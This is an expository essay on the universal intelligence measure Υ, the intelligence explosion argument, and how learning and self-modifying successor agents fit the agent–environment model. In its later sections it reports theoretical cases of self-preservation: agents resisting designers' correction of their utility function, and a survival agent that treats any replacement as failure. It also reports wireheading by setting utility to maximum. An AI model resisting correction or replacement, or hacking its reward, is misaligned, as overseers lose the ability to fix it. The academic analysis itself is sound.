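# Intelligence of a Fixed Policy and Improvement Across Successor Agents

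## What do formal measures of intelligence score, and what does the singularity argument claim?

An intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, and those design better ones, until the latest far exceed any human. The idea goes back to the 1960s. It depends on comparing intelligence, since each machine has to be more intelligent than its maker. Psychologists have long disputed what intelligence is even in people, and comparing a person with a program, or two very different programs, is harder still. One response is to define intelligence mathematically. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition that assigns one number to any system able to act and to receive signals in return. Hutter (2012) applied it to the singularity in *Can Intelligence Explode?*.

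### Agents, environments and histories

Legg and Hutter distilled a large collection of existing definitions into an informal one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make it exact, they use a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In this model, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent sends back an action, and the exchange repeats without end. The complete record up to any moment is called the history, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on.

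The reward takes the place of a goal. An examiner cannot explain a task in words to a rat, or to every possible agent, but can reward the right behaviour.

The theory defines an agent as a policy, a function π that takes any history and gives a probability for each action the agent might take next. Legg and Hutter allow π to be a computer program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Two systems count as the same agent if they would act alike after every possible history, even if they work differently inside. The environment is a similar function, μ, that takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each observation and reward that might come next.

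Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or zero. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess 1 after every history. That policy does badly if the coins are heavily biased. A more elaborate policy would count the heads so far and change its guess if another number seemed more likely. It would still be one policy, because a single function can give different guesses after different histories.

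### From rewards to a score

The value of a policy in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward that the policy can expect there. If the game never ends, the measure must specify how much early rewards count against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a fixed factor per round, but then which agent scores higher depends on the factor, and an agent judged this way has no reason to plan beyond a certain number of rounds. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. This keeps every value at or below 1 and leaves the weighting of early and late rewards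 to each environment's own reward scheme.

The Two Coins Game as first described breaks this rule, because a dollar a round adds up without limit. Suppose instead that the game lasts a hundred rounds and each correct guess earns a reward of 0.01. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 0.5, and always guessing 0 has a value of 0.25. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and one head 18 per cent, so always guessing 1 has a value of only 0.18. A counting policy that guesses 1 for ten rounds, and then guesses whichever number has come up most often, has a value of about 0.75 with the biased coins. With the fair coins its value is about 0.49, slightly less than that of always guessing 1, because chance runs sometimes lead it to guess 0 or 2.

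Which of the two policies is more intelligent? Each wins in one environment. To settle such cases Legg and Hutter add up a policy's values over all environments and give each environment a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that keeps total reward within the cap. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it, while a long string of random digits has no description much shorter than itself. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition requires a fixed universal computer, the reference machine, to run all the programs. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every additional bit. If the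 biased game needs a program three bits longer than the fair game does, it counts for one eighth as much. If we include only these two games and set the fair game's weight to 1, always guessing 1 earns 0.5 + 0.18/8, or about 0.52, and counting earns 0.49 + 0.75/8, or about 0.58.

Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but nobody would give a candidate credit for finding it. If simple environments have more weight, agents that favour simple explanations do better on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum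 reward whatever the agent does.

Breadth therefore matters a great deal. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very high value in the chess environment and low values nearly everywhere else, so Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that only records which actions have tended to bring reward after each observation. That program scores below a version with a memory of two rounds instead of one.

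The weights sum to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, so Υ assigns every agent, as Hutter puts it, a number between zero and one. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a slightly different version of the measure and point out that one computable environment always gives the maximum reward and another always gives none, whatever the agent does, so no agent can fail everywhere or succeed everywhere.

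The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined some years before the measure. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment and weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far. It then works through all the ways the interaction might continue and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every input, so no computer can run AIXI or compute Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a workable substitute for Υ. They generated random environment programs in a language of a few symbols, discarded those that ran too long, let an agent interact with each of the rest, and averaged its rewards. Short programs appear more often in such a sample, so a plain average already gives simpler environments more weight. The existence of a highest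 score bears on claims about an intelligence explosion, as does the choice of reference machine, which can change how agents rank.

### The argument for an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

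Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the machine should be able to improve on itself, a step that Good left to the reader. If people designed the machine, it is at best the most intelligent machine that people can design. Because it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they can, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine.

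The philosopher Chalmers wanted to put the argument in numbered premises so that an opponent would have to say which one to deny. He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that (1) there will be AI, (2) if there is AI, there will be AI+, and (3) if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++. He loosely allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. He also assumes that no "defeaters" intervene, meaning disasters, a lack of inclination to build such systems, or active prevention.

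Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. He bases the second on how most technology develops. A learning algorithm or a program can usually be improved, whereas biological reproduction cannot easily be extended to produce cleverer children. The third premise is Good's idea, which Chalmers supports by induction over successive systems. The induction requires that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

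These premises are meaningful only if one can compare intelligence across very different things. Chalmers acknowledges this and makes the "simplifying assumption" that "there is an intelligence measure that assigns an intelligence value to arbitrary systems". He leaves the measure unspecified in the main argument, but later sketches how to do without it by replacing intelligence with specific capacities such as programming ability. Hutter, who agrees with most of the analysis, remarks that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition.

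Υ looks like a good candidate for the missing measure of intelligence. An agent's Υ does not depend on how other agents perform, whereas an IQ score locates a person within a population, and the population of machines changes with every new model. Υ also gives a number, not just a ranking. The definition of AI++ requires a number because it compares distances, placing AI++ "as far beyond" a human as a human is beyond a mouse.

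Chalmers makes two further stipulations that fit Υ well. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, to avoid disputes over whether a machine could really understand anything or be conscious. A policy is a complete set of such dispositions. He also does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. In the agent–environment model, the agent and environment take turns, and the model does not include the time an agent spends computing its next action, so a fast and a slow implementation of the same policy have the same Υ.

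### One word in two senses

A fixed definition also helps in assessing the argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous. Good's remark about the last invention came with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much later writing concerns what happens if it is not. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the usual argument for that danger relies on an ambiguity. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, these premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

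Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end, and they include Legg and Hutter's definition in this category. This shift in meaning makes the argument invalid, and they argue that using one meaning throughout makes a premise fail. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them, as people do, so one can no longer assume that it would stick to any goal whatever. A merely instrumental system would keep its goal, but it is unclear how it would become dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any person, yet they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the board. If a Go program could work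 out that robbing a bank to bribe its opponent would help it win, Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would use its present goal to judge whether another would be better. A machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible would choose whatever leads to more paperclips, and in most situations that means keeping its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal, but even then the first machine gives way for the sake of paperclips.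 He also answers that the Go program could consider the thoughts that seem closed to it and find them false. If "better" means "more games won", the program would reject the thought that something is better than winning at Go.

Häggström's reservation concerns moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them, then most of his reasoning fails. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and because he concludes only that there is a risk, he thinks his conclusion holds despite this uncertainty.

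Häggström's reply seems sufficient on the question of meaning, because both premises can be stated with a single, instrumental notion of intelligence, and Υ is an exact version of that notion. Υ also weakens the example of the Go program. A system that is superb at Go and helpless elsewhere has a low Υ, for the same reason as Deep Blue, so a high score already implies the breadth that Müller and Cannon find missing. However, a definition cannot show that the premises are true, and Υ's single total can hide losses. Häggström notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and he counts an agent as more intelligent only if it gains on some of them and loses on none. A policy can have a higher Υ than another while doing worse in a great many environments, as the counting player does with fair coins.

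A more serious problem for the explosion argument is that Good and Chalmers describe intelligence that grows, while Υ(π) does not change over time. The policy π already specifies what the agent does after every history, including those a million rounds long in which it has learned all it ever will, and the value in each environment covers the whole interaction from the first signal onward. In the example with two games, the counting player scores about 0.58 for its play over all hundred rounds, and this score does not rise when the player discovers that the coins are biased. A higher Υ requires a different policy. Good's argument does involve different machines, each designed by the one before, but the model that defines Υ contains a single agent facing a single environment and does not include building another agent.

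## Can a fixed policy become more intelligent by learning?

Learning does not raise a policy's Υ, because the score already covers everything the agent will ever learn. An agent may act differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday in the same situation, but it is following the same policy with a longer history.

### Learning as part of the policy

Many learning programs change internally as they run, which can make it seem that each change produces a new policy. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a table that estimates the reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, the program moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random. SARSA, a similar method,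 updates the table using the estimate for the action the program actually takes next instead of the highest one. As the table changes, a program using either method may turn left at a junction one day and right at the same junction the next.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that such a program still follows a single policy. Its map from situations to actions changes, but its policy is a map from histories to actions, which stays the same. The starting table, the update rule and the full history are enough to calculate the current table, and from it the probability of each possible next action. They therefore exclude ordinary learning from the self-modification they study, in which an agent replaces the policy itself.

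Legg and Hutter write that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. In their model, Kasparov would adjust to the new rules under the policy he already had. Engineers who reworked Deep Blue would give it a different policy, and possibly a different Υ.

An agent that learns well has a higher Υ from the outset. Legg and Hutter note that the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from experience. Speed matters a great deal in one of their sample environments, where the agent has two actions, up and down, and in round k earns 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before. The best policy is to alternate. Because the reward halves every round, all the rewards after round ten add up to about 0.001, so an agent that needs ten rounds to notice the pattern gains almost nothing from noticing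 it. The counting player in the biased coin game also waits ten rounds before it adapts, but the rewards in that game are spread evenly over a hundred rounds, so it loses little by waiting.

### The child and the adult

Intelligence can mean what a person can do now or what a person can come to do. The psychologist H. Woodrow, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined it in the second sense, as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Children learn and adapt quickly, and in that respect they may be very intelligent. But they lack knowledge and make mistakes that an adult would avoid, including mistakes in reasoning, so one could equally say that a child's intelligence is low and will increase.

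IQ scores don't show whether children become more intelligent by learning, because they compare children with others of the same age. Under the original formula, a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 (12 ÷ 10 × 100). A child who stays average for their age keeps an IQ of 100, however much they learn. The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has accumulated. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence.

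Legg and Hutter treat the disagreement as a question of time scale. An agent might have to succeed at a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They argue that immediate success reflects experience rather than intelligence, and that eventual success may require very little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions until one worked. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

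Most standard intelligence tests consist of one-off questions and do not directly measure the ability to learn, so a person who learns quickly but has had little schooling may do badly on them. Legg and Hutter prefer what psychologists call a dynamic test, in which the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and observes how the person adapts. Υ works in this way because it counts reward over the whole interaction. A knowledgeable agent earns reward from the first round, while a fast learner catches up later, and each environment's reward scheme determines how much reward the learner loses in the meantime. Both Woodrow's capacity to acquire capacity and the capacity the agent has at the start contribute to the total.

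This is enough to compare two agents that begin at the same moment. It does not give one person separate scores at ages five and thirty, unless the tester treats the thirty-year-old as a new agent whose history begins with the test. In practice, a tester has to choose such a starting point. Legg and Hutter consider estimating Υ by running an agent through environments in order of program length, and they note that the tester would have to reset the agent's state so that it could not raise its score by learning how the list is ordered. The tester could reset a learning program to its initial state or to its state after a year of use, and the results may differ.

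### Scoring a policy from a later starting point

The choice of starting point suggests a natural way to give Υ a date. Let h be the history up to some moment. The continuation of π after h is the policy that responds to any new history h′ as π would respond to h followed by h′:

π_h(h′) = π(hh′)

The continuation is a complete policy, so it has its own score, Υ(π_h). If learning makes an agent more intelligent, Υ(π_h) should be higher than Υ(π).

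Reinforcement learning researchers already measure a policy's value from a particular point in time. Everitt and colleagues define the value of a policy after a history as the total utility the agent can expect from then on, given its beliefs about the environment, with later utility counting for less. This value concerns the setting in which the agent has been learning. By contrast, Υ(π_h) evaluates the continuation from the beginning of every environment, most of which have nothing to do with h.

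An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose there are only two environments, each with a weight of 1/2 and each lasting ten rounds. In the first, pressing "left" earns 0.1 every round and pressing "right" earns nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. A learner tries left first and then keeps pressing whichever button earns a reward. It earns 1.0 in the first environment. In the second, it earns nothing in the first round and 0.9 over the other nine, so its score is (1.0 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95.

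Suppose the learner is in the environment that rewards pressing right, and has discovered this. Its continuation depends on what its policy would do if right stopped being rewarded, which has not happened so far. One version of the learner stops adapting and will press right whatever happens, while another will still switch to left after a round without reward.

| Policy | Earns in the left environment | Earns in the right environment | Score |
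|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at the start | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Continuation that freezes on right | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Continuation that can still switch | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Both continuations earn 1.0 in the environment the learner has experienced, up from 0.9, but neither has a higher general score. The flexible one has changed its first guess from left to right, which raises its score in one environment and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The frozen one can no longer adapt, and its general score has fallen by almost half. An agent can therefore improve in its own environment without raising its general score. Engineers may create a frozen agent like this when they train a Q-learning program and then switch off the updates before putting it to use, which fixes its table.

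Before any learning, the two versions both score 0.95, because in these environments an action that has been rewarded once is always rewarded afterwards. Their scores would differ in an environment where the reward switched from one action to the other halfway through, and the full Υ includes such environments.

No policy can score above 0.95 in the example, since the first press is always a guess, so the learner had no room to improve. Likewise, AIXI has the highest Υ of any policy, so none of its continuations, which are also policies, can score higher. Yet AIXI constantly learns from evidence, shifting its confidence towards the environments that fit its history, whereas the continuation's Υ still uses the original weights, which depend only on simplicity. After a thousand tosses of biased coins, AIXI is well prepared for more biased coins but may earn less reward if the next game is fair.

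A policy's continuation can score higher than the policy itself, and learning may be the reason. An agent might pick up a habit that is useful in many environments, such as trying another action when one stops paying. But a higher score does not prove that the agent has learned anything. For example, a policy for the same two environments could press left for the first ten rounds and then behave like the learner. Its score is 0.5, while its continuation after ten rounds scores 0.95. The policy ignores everything that happens in those ten rounds, so the score rises only because the delay built into its rule has ended.

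Some other measures of intelligence are meant to change over time. Gamez (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposes to measure how accurately a system predicts, partly because rewards can depend on physical strength. If two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, only the stronger one will get the reward. In early experiments, he used his algorithm to track the "changing intelligence" of an agent as it explored a maze. Such a score applies to the agent at a particular time. However, a rise in one maze would not by itself show that the agent had become better at predicting anything outside it, for the same reason that the learner's improvement from 0.9 to 1.0 was not general.

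### Ability that the environment supplies

The score of a continuation can also rise greatly when the policy itself has contributed very little. A policy could press left until its observations contain a computer program in some agreed format, then run that program and take the actions it outputs. The policy needs little more than an interpreter, which is software that runs code written in a programming language. If the program it receives is that of an excellent agent p, and p starts afresh from that point, the continuation behaves exactly as p would. Its score is therefore Υ(p), which may be close to the highest that any program can reach.

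The policy's original score hardly reflects this possibility. Few simple environments give the agent a useful program, and an environment that reliably gives it p must be complex enough to contain a description of p. If the shortest such description takes 1,000 bits, environments of this kind have a weight of roughly 2^(−1000). In other environments, the policy presses left forever or runs the first program it receives. If that program always presses right, the policy will press right from then on.

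By Legg and Hutter's standard, the continuation that runs p is intelligent. They discuss an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. They reply that an agent with a very high Υ succeeds in a wide range of environments, and that they do not care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. The same reply applies to an agent that receives its abilities ready-made, so Υ(π_h) is a correct score for the continuation. But the difference between Υ(π) and Υ(π_h) does not measure how well the policy learned, because the ability came from p, which the environment supplied.

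The program-running policy differs from a human pupil, though partly in degree, since pupils may also get most of what they know from teachers and books. A pupil has to work out a method from examples and incomplete explanations, can learn it from many different lessons, and may notice when a lesson is wrong. The policy acquires an ability only when the environment presents a complete program for it, and it runs a bad program as readily as a good one.

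Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability if someone "educated" it properly and speed did not matter. If education can include giving the machine a program, it could acquire every ability that a program can have. But the same is true of every interpreter, however crude, so this result cannot help to rank them.

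A more useful notion of potential must include how hard the ability is to acquire. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, note that people usually understand a potential ability in terms of how quickly and how probably the subject would attain it. They develop definitions for machines, find that a machine's potential depends on which environments it is likely to encounter, and also analyse the potential of the environments themselves. Under the simplicity weights of Υ, the program-running policy is very unlikely to encounter a program that would make it highly intelligent. Among people who write excellent programs and share them freely, it would very probably encounter one soon, even though its rule would be the same.

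## Where does a successor agent stand in the agent–environment model?

The model behind Υ contains only an agent and an environment, so describing a successor requires deciding where it belongs. The successor can be part of the environment, like anything else the agent makes. It can replace its builder and choose the later actions in the same interaction. Or it can count as a separate agent, with an empty initial history and its own score. This last case is the only one in which building successors produces a sequence of scores that can rise.

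### A successor in the environment

Suppose an agent has a job that lasts a hundred rounds. If it does the work itself, it gets a reward of 0.005 a round, or 0.5 in total. It can instead spend the first twenty rounds, without reward, writing a program that does the job for the remaining eighty for a reward of 0.01 a round. An agent that writes the program has a value of 0.8 in this environment.

In the model, the program is a tool, like a hammer. The builder's actions produce it, and its work reaches the builder as reward. The builder's Υ includes the 0.8, multiplied by the weight of the environment, from the outset, so it does not rise when the program starts work. The program's own Υ is not part of the calculation. A program that can do only this job and one that could learn almost any job would both raise the builder's value from 0.5 to 0.8. An environment could test the program on many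 jobs and base the reward on the results, but that reward would still go to the builder.

### A successor that replaces its builder

An agent that rewrites its own code hands its role over to the new code. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁)

The outward action ǎₜ affects the environment, and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. That policy receives the history so far and outputs an outward action and a name. If a policy outputs its own name, the agent stays the same. The names could be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into policies. Some policies cannot have names, because a policy chooses a name after every possible history, and there are more ways to make those choices than there are names. The agent can switch to any named policy in any round.

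In each of the two environments described earlier, pressing one button, left or right, gives a reward of 0.1 a round for ten rounds. Suppose an agent starts with a policy called Starter, which presses left after every history and names a policy called Checker as its successor. If pressing left gave a reward in round one, Checker presses left in round two and names a policy that always presses left. Otherwise, it presses right and names a policy that always presses right. Each of these final policies names itself as its successor.

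The agent's expected reward depends on which policy we assume will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define a "realistic" measure, which gives the probabilities of future histories when the policy in force at each step chooses the action. Their "ignorant" measure gives the probabilities that would hold if the initial policy chose every action. Under the ignorant measure, Starter presses left ten times, earning 1.0 in one environment and nothing in the other, an average of 0.5. Under the realistic measure, the agent earns 1.0 in one and 0.9 in the other, an average of 0.95.

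An agent that plans with the ignorant measure makes the same forecasts whichever successor policy it names, so it has no reason to prefer one to another and might name one that ruins its performance. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers who assume that actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build such agents.

An agent that plans with the realistic measure does consider what its successor would do. Theorem 16 in the same paper applies to such an agent under two conditions. First, neither its beliefs about the environment nor its utility function may depend on which policies it has named. Second, its initial policy must be optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected utility by the realistic measure. If both conditions hold, every policy the agent adopts will choose actions exactly as good, by the initial policy's standard, as those the initial policy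 would have chosen, whatever the agent observes.

The proof works one round at a time. If a possible successor would act worse than the initial policy after just one observation, naming it lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. An optimal policy will therefore not name that successor. The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own actions can lead to, so a successor may still act disastrously after a history that will never occur.

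The theorem also requires the agent to judge the future by its present utility function. In an example from the paper, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to a constant 1, the maximum. An agent that scores the future by whatever function it will have at that time would exploit the bug, but one that meets the conditions of Theorem 16 would not, because a successor with nothing to gain from winning would win fewer games. Häggström's paperclip machine keeps its goal for the same reason. A drawback acknowledged in the paper is that the agent will also resist its designers if they want to correct a mistake in the utility function.

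### One score for the whole chain

Each replacement changes the policy, but the agent's Υ stays the same if every policy in the chain is deterministic and the observations and rewards depend only on outward actions, not on the names.

1. Before anything has happened, the initial policy outputs one outward action and one name.
2. The environment returns an observation and a reward. The policy that now has control sees a definite history, so it too outputs one outward action and one name. A different observation might have led to a different action and name, but each observation leads to only one of each.
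3. The same holds in every later round. The record of outward actions, observations and rewards therefore determines which policy is in control, and so determines the next outward action.
4. It follows that a single function, σ, gives the chain's outward action after every outward history. Where the chain could never produce a history, σ may give any action.

A function from histories to actions is a policy. Everitt and colleagues construct such a policy, σ, which they call the associated world policy, and prove that it has the same value as the chain, given the agent's own beliefs and utility function. They do not apply this result to Υ, but the construction of σ does not depend on which environment the agent is in, so the chain and σ earn the same expected reward in every environment that Υ covers. Their weighted sums are therefore equal, and the whole chain has the single score Υ(σ).

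For the chain that begins with Starter, σ is the learner that tries the left button and then keeps pressing whichever button gives reward. It scores 0.95, although either of the policies the chain can end in would score only 0.5 alone. Someone who saw only the button presses could not tell whether three policies had succeeded one another or one policy had learned.

The argument still holds when policies act at random. Several sequences of names may then fit the same outward history, but their relative probabilities depend only on the policies, so averaging over them again gives one function that assigns a probability to each outward action. The second condition matters more. For example, if new code makes the processor run hotter and a sensor reports the temperature, two chains that take the same outward actions can receive different observations, and σ no longer describes everything that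 affects the reward.

### A successor as a separate agent

To give a successor its own score, a tester has to start it with an empty history in every environment. For example, an agent might always press left in the two button environments but type out the learner's code in another environment that has a keyboard. If only the button environments count, this agent scores 0.5 and its successor, the learner, scores 0.95. If the learner then wrote a better program, that program would have a third score.

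These scores can rise because each belongs to a different policy, but they do not show which agent built which. The learner would score 0.95 even if a person had written it or its code had appeared by chance. To call a set of scored agents a lineage, we must also know that each agent produced the next, which Υ leaves out. When the successor is part of the environment, the model represents the act of building it but gives it no score.

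### Why an optimal agent gains nothing from a successor

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves a result close to Theorem 16. After each history, his agent chooses the pair of action and next policy with the highest expected value. Proposition 8.1 states that this agent will never modify itself if the environment can access it only through actions and observations, it has enough computing power to find the best pair, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The last assumption is made because a change that brings no benefit is not worth the effort.

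The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history another policy would do strictly better than the agent's own. Then there must be some observation after which the other policy makes a better choice of action and successor. But the agent's own policy makes the best possible choice after every history, so no such observation exists.

Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption about strict improvement and allow an optimal agent to switch to an equally good policy. They show that any switch it makes is harmless. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.

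Both results depend on the fact that an agent without limits could itself do whatever a successor would do after a given history. AIXI is such an agent, and it also has the highest Υ. But an agent can be optimal according to its own goal and beliefs, which is the standard these proofs use, and still have a low Υ. An agent that plays chess optimally and cares about nothing else has no reason to get better at anything else unless that would help its chess.

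Self-modification could even lower an agent's Υ. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may make an agent explore so that it does not get stuck with a false model of the world. Exploration usually lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it, so the agent may replace itself with a version that does not explore, and lose a way of finding out whether its model is wrong. Hibbard makes the related point that an agent cannot use its present model to predict that another model would be more accurate. It has to compare models with the record of past events, and in his design it does this automatically rather than by choice.

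None of this refutes the argument for an intelligence explosion, which begins with human designers and machines that are far from optimal. Such designers overlook good actions and run out of time or memory, so a successor may do what they could not. The optimality results do imply that the gains must come from overcoming these limits, because a designer without limits would gain nothing from a successor, at least by its own standard.

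*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a limited agent that replaces itself. The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, typically a sub-optimal one, and a second program that searches for proofs. Its code includes axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment, and how utility depends on rewards and the computing resources used. The search program generates possible rewrites of the code along with attempted proofs. When it proves that making a rewrite now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace all of the code, including the search program.

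If a Gödel machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A successful proof must therefore show that the rewrite is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine has to pass up any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and with limited resources it also passes up those whose proofs would take too long. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees the quality of any rewrite the machine makes, but he concedes that in some contrived environments it would never find a proof and so would never rewrite itself.

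On deterministic hardware, a Gödel machine's initial code and inputs determine every rewrite it makes. By the reasoning above, the machine and all its later versions are one policy with one Υ, however much it improves on its original program.

### Speed, hardware and damage

A rewrite can be worthwhile because the new code runs faster. A Gödel machine can prove the benefit of such a change, since its utility depends on computing time. Υ doesn't include computing time, so if each agent in a lineage responded exactly as its builder would, but ten times as fast, they would all have the same score.

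Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that because AIXI's definition ignores computing time, an actual agent built to it would compute forever and never take its first action. They contrast this with bounded optimality, a standard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It gives a policy a fixed time in each round, say a hundredth of a second on a particular machine, and substitutes a default action if the policy has not finished.

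Under a deadline, a difference in speed can cause a difference in behaviour. If the builder is too slow, the default action replaces its choice, while the successor chooses in time. The two then count as different policies and can have different scores. Orseau and Ring combine this approach with Υ to define a self-modifying agent with limits on computing steps and memory. In each round, it must choose both an action and its next policy within those limits, so its value depends partly on how well it chooses successors.

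By separating the agent from its environment, the model leaves out more than computing time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. But a real builder and its successor may run on the same processors and compete for the same memory, and either might damage the other.

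In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms could flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions instead of predicting them, so in the robot's place it would never learn that entering those rooms could change how it acts. It would keep returning to the same room, each time planning to behave properly.

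Hibbard argues that the standard equations cannot properly value self-improvement or self-protection. An agent with little memory cannot work out what it would decide with more memory, and the environment keeps changing while it tries. He proposes that the agent learn a model of itself from its past, including how valuable its earlier choices turned out to be, and use that model to estimate the value of additional resources.

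### Agents that their environment computes

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved the agent into the environment in stages. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the agent can change its own code, which the environment can read but not alter. Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment rewrite the code as well, although an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs it. This makes the agent mortal, because either it or the environment can replace its code with something that no longer pursues its goal.

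Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code, so being replaced by any successor, however capable, counts as a failure. They argue that an ordinary reinforcement learner could behave the same way if it were able to give itself the maximum reward, because the only remaining threat to that reward would be its own replacement. Their argument covers a simple case in which the only possible replacement is an agent that always takes the same useless action.

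*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* takes the next step: the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines what that policy will be. Reducing a chain to one policy no longer gives the initial agent a score that reflects its own choices, because the later actions come from whatever code the environment has written. An environment that contains the agent's code can also discriminate against it. Orseau and Ring observe that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

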